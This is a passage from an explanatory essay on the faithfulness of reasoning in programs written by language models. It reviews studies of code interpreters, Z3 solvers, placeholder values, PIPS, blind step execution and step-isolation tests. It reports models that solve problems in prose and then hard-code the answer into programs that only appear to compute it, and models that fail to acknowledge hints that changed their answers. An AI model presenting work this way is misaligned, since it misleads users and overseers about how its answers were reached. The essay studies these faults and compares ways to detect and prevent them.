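| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 58.6 | 41.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 49.0 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 56.0 | 44.0 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 52.7 | 47.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 54.6 | 45.4 |
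| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 52.4 | 47.6 |

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude from the averages that the interpreter improves answers and makes reasoning worse, but the two models that gained the most accuracy don't fit that conclusion. The interpreter added 19 points for o4-mini and 12 for Claude Opus 4, and the judge preferred the reasoning written with it, narrowly for o4-mini and clearly for Claude. For five other models, the interpreter changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and the judge preferred the reasoning written without it.

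The judge, GPT-5, is another reason for caution because it was also one of the seven models tested and had picked the problems. A model asked to grade proofs may favour a solution that looks like a proof, whether or not each step holds. The study's other measures also have weaknesses. One counts how many steps of a reference solution are missing, which penalises valid solutions that take a different route. Another uses a small model to score individual steps, and it gave its lowest scores to GPT-5, which got the most answers right.

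Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read up to ten solutions per model themselves, choosing those their measures had flagged as most suspect. In 54.3 percent of these, computation had replaced an argument. This confirms that the problem exists, but doesn't show how common it is, because they read only suspect cases.

Their error counts show that in nearly all the models, arithmetic mistakes became rarer with an interpreter and unjustified leaps became more common. One would expect roughly this pattern if a model stops looking for a reason once the code returns a plausible number. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints and derive the solution mathematically, the judge slightly preferred the new solutions, but accuracy fell from 27.0 to 25.1 percent.

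Often a reader doesn't need the proof. An engineer who wants one set of numbers that works can take the 6 to 11 and check it in seconds. But a claim about "all", "none", "smallest" or "best" needs an argument about the cases nobody tried, and a program that searches up to a limit doesn't contain one.

### What a solver leaves out

Declarative programs leave out even more of the process, because they contain no search for the reader to follow. In the puzzle about three chairs, Ann sits to the left of Bob, and Cy isn't in chair 1. For the Z3 solver, a model could write:

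```python
from z3 import *

ann, bob, cy = Ints("ann bob cy")
solve(Distinct(ann, bob, cy),
      ann >= 1, ann <= 3, bob >= 1, bob <= 3, cy >= 1, cy <= 3,
      ann < bob,
      cy != 1)
```

Z3 prints a seating that a reader can compare with the clues, but it doesn't show how it found that seating. Similarly, Lyu and colleagues' kitchen planner returns a plan without the plans it rejected, and their rule engine can reduce a chain of ten family relations to the word "grandson" without showing the steps in between.

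For a seating or a plan, this is usually a small loss, because the result is easy to check. It matters more when several results would do. Two seatings fit these clues: Ann-Bob-Cy and Ann-Cy-Bob. Z3 prints whichever it reaches first. If it puts Bob in chair 2, that is only because it happened to try that first, and neither the program nor its output shows this. To check for other seatings, the reader can add a line that rules out the first one and run the solver again. If it finds another, the clues did not determine the answer, and if it reports that none is left, the first seating was the only one.

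Solvers can also provide something that an ordinary program can't, which is a list of the conditions that force a result. Suppose the puzzle has a third clue, that Bob isn't in chair 2. Now only one seating works, with Ann in chair 1, Cy in chair 2 and Bob in chair 3. To learn why Ann must be in chair 1, the reader adds the opposite assumption, that she isn't. Z3 then reports that the conditions contradict each other, and on request it returns a set of conditions that are enough to produce the contradiction. The set is minimal if removing any one of them would make a seating possible again. (Solvers don't always reduce the set that far unless the user asks.)

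Apart from the basic rule that each person has their own chair, the minimal set here contains the assumption and the first two clues. The third clue isn't in it, so it isn't needed to work out where Ann sits. A reader can easily reconstruct the argument from this set. If neither Ann nor Cy is in chair 1, Bob must be, and then Ann can't be to his left.

A list like this depends only on the conditions, so it would be just as valid if Z3 had gone through the possibilities in a different order. It therefore doesn't record how the solver worked. Some solvers can write out their reasoning as a formal proof for a separate program to check. The check rules out a mistake in the search, but for a hard problem the proof can run to millions of tiny steps, and hardly anyone would learn anything from reading it. The short list is more useful to most people, such as someone whose meeting request has failed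 and who needs to know that only Melissa's and Frank's calendars clash.

Even a minimal set can be an incomplete explanation, because a problem can contain several independent contradictions and the solver may return only one. Melissa could move her appointment and still find that no time works. The set also contains the conditions as the model wrote them, and some may misstate the puzzle.

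## Designs that keep the answer out of the program writer's reach

In every example so far, the model that wrote the program had read the whole question, including the numbers, so it could have worked out the answer first and then written code to match. Withholding the numbers is one way to prevent this, because a model can't write an answer into a program without the values the answer depends on.

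For Ana's question, the model would receive this text:

> Tickets cost PRICE pounds each, and an order of MINIMUM or more gets DISCOUNT percent off. Ana buys TICKETS tickets and pays with MONEY pounds. How much change does she get?

It could then write a function with named inputs:

```python
def change(price, minimum, discount, tickets, money):
    cost = price * tickets
    if tickets >= minimum:
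        cost = cost * (1 - discount / 100)
    return money - cost
```

Python gets the numbers only when it runs the function. The table shows the result for Ana's order and for an order at another ticket office.

| Order | Price | Minimum | Discount | Tickets | Money | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 12 | 10 | 25 | 14 | 200 | 74 |
| Another | 8 | 20 | 10 | 25 | 250 | 70 |

The model could not have known either answer when it wrote the code. If *S* is the question without its values and *V* is the values, the two equations for the one-way pipeline become:

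*C* = *M*(*S*)

*A* = *E*(*C*, *V*)

This change also makes the measure that Al-Shedivat and colleagues proposed useful again, because someone who has the new function but not the input values can't tell what it will return, unless the function ignores its inputs.

The protection covers only values the model doesn't see. If the developer hides the payment but leaves the rest in the question, the model can still work out the discounted total and write `return money - 126`. If the developer hides only the price, the model can't calculate 126, but it can see that 14 is more than 10 and leave out the `if` line.

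Withholding the details would also help the rejected loan applicant. A model that writes the lending rule before it sees any applicant can't set the minimum income at 35,000 to refuse one person from a particular neighbourhood. It might still choose a bad threshold, but the same one would apply to everybody. Withholding the details doesn't reduce misreadings, since a model can misunderstand a discount rule just as easily without the numbers.

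### Placeholders, warnings and batches

Amonkar and colleagues tested this idea on Calendar Scheduling and Meeting Planning. They replaced every value with a placeholder, such as `Person1`, `Day1` or `T1` for a clock time, and shuffled the numbering so that `T1` was not necessarily earlier than `T2`. The program could look up the real values only when it ran.

In one calendar problem, two people need a meeting of length `D1` between `T3` and `T5`. The first is free all day, and the second is busy from `T3` to `T2` and from `T4` to `T6`. A model can still work out that `T2` is the first time worth trying, because the second person is busy from the start of the working day until then. But without the values, it can't tell whether the gap between `T2` and `T4` is long enough.

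The researchers also tried two milder measures. The first was to add a warning to the prompt. One version told the model not to work out the answer in its trace and then write code that outputs it, and the other told it not to do arithmetic with the given values in prose. The second measure was to put five problems in one prompt and ask for five programs. They expected this to discourage solving in prose, because a model can design its approach once for all five problems but has to solve each one separately.

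The table shows the average change from the ordinary prompt. The researchers ran the measures on different sets of problems, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

| Measure | Solver-like tokens per problem | Solver-like share of the trace | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning against precomputed answers | −23% | −5.3 points | +1 point |
| Warning against arithmetic in prose | −15% | −5.8 points | no change |
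| Five problems per prompt | −62% | −2 points | −5.9 points |
| Placeholders | −97% | −25 points | +2.6 points |

With placeholders, solver-like text fell from 2,820 tokens per problem to 78, and the share of traces containing any of it fell from 94 to 15 percent. The true drop may be larger, because a person who reread ten placeholder paragraphs that Gemma had labelled solver-like found that only four were.

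The rise in accuracy is within the margin of error, so the safe conclusion is that placeholders did not hurt accuracy. GPT-OSS did improve on Meeting Planning in Python, from 66 to 82 percent. In 13 of the 28 problems it newly got right, its earlier program had inherited something from the trace. The change made Qwen's reasoning 54 percent longer per problem. In the longest traces the researchers read, the extra text was about making the program work for values the model couldn't see, such as a period that ends at midnight. GPT-OSS's reasoning became 31 percent shorter.

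The warnings lowered the solver-like share of the trace by about a quarter, from an average of 20 percent, but most traces still contained some solving. GPT-OSS's hard-coded itineraries almost disappeared, while the number of its partly fixed programs on the same problems rose from 11 to 15 with one warning and fell to 7 with the other. The partly fixed programs still followed an order of visits chosen in the trace. This is arguably worse for readers than a hard-coded itinerary, because they can recognise a printed list of sentences at a glance but may mistake a fixed order for part of the method.

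Batching shortened all parts of the reasoning by about the same proportion, so solving took up nearly as large a share of the trace as before. Accuracy fell most on the logic grid puzzles, by 15 to 26 points. On the two scheduling tasks in Python, GPT-OSS did slightly better with batches of two, five or ten, so the effect on accuracy seems to depend on the kind of problem.

### Questions whose values can't be removed

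Amonkar and colleagues used placeholders on only two of their four datasets, those where the values "separate cleanly from the structure". Every calendar problem, for example, gives some people, their busy periods and the length of the meeting, so a program can be complete except for the times.

Replacing Ann, Bob and Cy with `Person1`, `Person2` and `Person3` in the puzzle about three chairs leaves it just as easy for the model to solve, because the clues still place the first person to the left of the second and rule out chair 1 for the third. A developer could also hide the clues and ask for a general program that accepts any clues as data, but then someone else would have to translate the clues into data, which was the model's job.

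Questions that rely on general knowledge have the opposite difficulty. A model asked whether ITEM would sink in water can write a line that compares two densities, but most of answering the question is finding the item's density, and the model can't supply that value (0.6 g/cm³ for a pear) without knowing what the item is.

A script can also take the values out of the question if it comes from a benchmark whose questions follow a template. But Ana types her question in her own words, so another language model would probably have to read it and pick out the 12, the 14 and the 200.

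### Extracting the inputs first

*Once Upon an Input* describes Per-Instance Program Synthesis (PIPS), a method in which the model itself does this job. PIPS works on almost any question, including questions about pictures, but it is less effective than placeholders at keeping the answer from the program writer.

The model first estimates whether code would suit the question. It gives ten probabilities, such as the probability that a first attempt at a program would run without debugging, and a small statistical classifier uses them to determine whether to use code. If not, the model answers with a chain of thought.

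Otherwise, the model lists the relevant facts in a structured format. For Ana, this might be:

```json
{"price": 12, "minimum": 10, "discount": 25, "tickets": 14, "money": 200}
```

It then writes a function, `solve(symbols)`, that takes this list as its input, and Python runs it. Next, a language model checks the program and its output against eight criteria. The first is that the program uses its inputs to compute the answer. Others cover bugs, the format of the answer, mistakes in the extracted facts and whether the output is sensible. If the checker reports a problem, the model revises the program, the facts or both, for up to 30 rounds. If no version passes, the system uses the last one.

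Gemini-2.0-Flash had hard-coded more than half of its Program of Thoughts answers on the algorithmic tasks. PIPS reduced undesirable programs on these tasks by 65.1 percent. Undesirable programs include hard-coded ones and those with syntax errors, unfinished code or the wrong type of output.

The study averages accuracy over all 30 tasks with a harmonic mean, which low scores pull down strongly (the harmonic mean of 10 and 90 is 18). Compared with Program of Thoughts, the study's method raised this average from 11.5 to 20.1 percent for Gemini-2.0-Flash, from 34.0 to 39.7 for o4-mini and from 29.7 to 30.5 for GPT-4.1-mini. Without the checker, Gemini still gained 5.6 of its 8.6 points, so most of its improvement came from the other parts of the method.

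Removing hard-coded answers was the most common repair but raised accuracy the least. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points on the 1,138 questions where PIPS replaced a hard-coded program, compared with 20 points on the 200 questions where it fixed a syntax error. The smaller gain may be because many of the hard-coded answers were already right. On the true-or-false expressions, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 46.9 to 41.9 percent even though the share of its programs that did non-trivial computation rose from 24.4 to 63.7 percent. Gemini's accuracy on the same task more than doubled.

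The decision to use code can also be wrong. When only one approach, code or chain of thought, would have given the right answer, Gemini's classifier picked that approach 65.3 percent of the time. And when PIPS avoids a hard-coded program by using a chain of thought, the user gets an explanation with all the usual problems of a chain of thought. This evidently happened with the family relations in CLUTRR, where o4-mini wrote a program that did substantive computation for only 2.5 percent of questions.

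The main weakness, compared with placeholders, is that the model sees the full question throughout. It can solve Ana's problem before it extracts anything, and then list these facts:

```json
{"discounted_total": 126, "money": 200}
```

A function that subtracts one from the other uses its inputs, so it meets the first criterion. The checker might still flag the extracted facts, but it is a language model and can miss things. Its instructions also allow reasoning that is specific to one question, such as a decision tree with fixed branches. The study acknowledges that the extraction step "still lacks faithfulness guarantees".

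One of the study's examples is the question about large things in front of the cyan object and behind the brown ball. Program of Thoughts had got it wrong, but PIPS listed five objects with their colours, sizes and *x* and *y* positions, and its final program returned the correct answer, 1.

The question is about front and back, but the program compares the objects' *x* positions, which normally run from left to right. It counts a yellow cube. Comparing the *y* positions instead, with larger values nearer the viewer, also gives 1 but counts a green cube. The program computes its answer from explicit inputs, yet it appears to be right by luck. A reader can at least find this out by checking each object in the explicit list against the picture.

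### Passing the steps to another model

A developer can also leave the writer unchanged and test whether another model can get the answer from the writer's output. *TRUE* (Yang, 2026) does this with steps in prose, which must not state any intermediate result or the final answer. For Ana, the steps might be to multiply the price of 12 by 14 tickets, take 25 percent off if there are at least ten tickets, and subtract the result from 200. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, receives the steps without the question and carries them out, using conventional software for operations such as arithmetic.

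Yang tested 200 questions from each of six benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the steps, and Yang measured how many of the writer's correct answers this "blind" executor recovered. Averaged over four ways of prompting the writer, the executor recovered 98.1 percent on GSM8K, 95.4 percent on the harder math problems in MATH, and 38.5 percent on HotpotQA, where questions combine several facts.

The test catches steps that leave out something the answer needs. If the writer answers 74 but its steps omit the discount, the executor gets 32. The writer's accuracy alone wouldn't reveal the omission. Plan-and-Solve prompting asks for a plan before the solution. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it was right 70.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.5 percent for an ordinary chain of thought. But the executor failed to recover 54.3 percent of Plan-and-Solve's right answers, compared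 with 4.2 percent of the chain of thought's.

A successful run shows that the steps are sufficient to reach the answer, but not that the writer used them. A model that recalled 74 from its training data could write correct steps afterwards, and the executor would still reach 74. The test also counts only correct answers as successes. If the writer overlooks the discount in both its steps and its answer of 32, the steps fail the test even though they account for that answer exactly.

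A failure doesn't always lie with the steps either, because the executor is a language model with limits of its own. On HotpotQA, it may lack a fact that a step requires it to look up. It can also do better than the writer. When the weaker GPT-4.1-nano wrote the steps for BIG-Bench Hard, the executor correctly answered 24.6 percent of the questions that GPT-4.1-nano had answered wrongly. Some of those steps were probably sound but badly carried out, though the executor may also have corrected others while following them.

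Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) use a similar check to train a model in *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*. The model being trained, called the speaker, writes its reasoning and an answer. The researchers cut the reasoning off after 25, 50 and 75 percent of its lines and give each partial version to three other models, called listeners, which finish the reasoning and answer. The speaker earns a reward each time a listener reaches the speaker's answer. The researchers call this "soft" execution, in contrast to running a program.

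Training Qwen3-14B on this reward alone made it more likely to acknowledge hints that had changed its answers, by an average of 4.1 percentage points across four benchmarks, but lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points. The full method, which adds separate training on correct final answers, raised acknowledgments by 2.5 points, from about 66 to 68 percent, and accuracy by 1.8 points. These gains are small, and they essentially disappeared when the researchers used a single listener, which they tried on two of the benchmarks.

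This check penalises reasoning that supports a different answer from the one the speaker gives. If the speaker argues for (B) and then answers (C), the listeners will probably choose (B). But the listeners also see the question, and all three could work out Ana's change from it alone. The speaker would therefore get full marks for any reasoning that didn't confuse them, whether or not its own answer depended on that reasoning. The listeners also only have to agree with the speaker, so a misreading they all share earns the same reward as a correct answer.

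The reward might encourage the speaker to state its answer early, where the listeners can copy it, but that doesn't seem to have happened much. On three of the four benchmarks, the trained model needed more of its reasoning before it could answer correctly, and on the fourth it needed very slightly less. By contrast, training the model directly to mention hints raised acknowledgments by about 13 points but made its answers depend less on the rest of its reasoning, so rewarding one sign of faithfulness may not improve the others.

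### Running one step by itself

Neither of these checks tests whether an individual step uses its stated inputs. *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) presents a test for this, using a method called Program Trace Prompting. The prompt describes Python functions without their contents and shows what a record of running them would look like. The model then writes such a record for a new question, without any code being run. Asked whether it is plausible that a soccer player scored a touchdown, it might write that `sport_for` returned "soccer" for the player and "American football" for the touchdown, and that `consistent_sports` compared the two and returned false.

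Because each step has a name and stated inputs, the researchers could take one out and have the model perform it in a fresh prompt with only those inputs. They put the new result back into the record, had the model write the rest again, and compared many such records with the originals. If the step depended only on its stated inputs, the new records should not differ systematically from the originals.

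To see whether the test worked, they deliberately removed the first input from `consistent_sports`, so that the step had to compare two sports while being given only one. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 98.4 percent compared with 97.4 before, because the model could read the missing sport in the earlier text. When the model performed the broken step in isolation, its result matched the original only 56.8 percent of the time.

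Even then, the final answers were right 97.4 percent of the time. The model often added a second comparison later in the record, where it could see the earlier text again, and used that result. The only visible sign was that the average record grew from 4.30 steps to 4.65. Cohen and Cohen therefore also compared the number and order of the steps, and found that accuracy was the least sensitive measure.

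They applied the test to 25 steps from 12 language tasks, using a Claude model from 2024. Three steps changed significantly, but the cause of one change was unclear because restarting the record partway through may also have changed that step. The other two came from a task about finding errors in translations. Steps that drew on unstated information therefore seem to have been rare in these tasks, though the test can only detect such steps and can't prove that the others used only stated information. It also doesn't check whether a step's result is true, since a model that misidentifies a soccer player as a rugby player will probably do so in isolation as well.

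Ordinary Python code doesn't need this test, because a function like `change` receives its five inputs and has no access to Ana's question. Python also rules out a mistake that caused 22 percent of the wrong answers Cohen and Cohen examined. In those answers, every step was correct, but the model made an error between steps, most often by copying the wrong value into the next one.

The test would be more useful for programs that call a language model partway through. With a system like *Chain of Code*, a developer could rerun the call `should_approve(applicant)` with only the applicant's income and debts. If the decision changed, something else in the original request had influenced it. Making every call this way would remove that influence, as long as whoever fills in the applicant's details leaves out the address.
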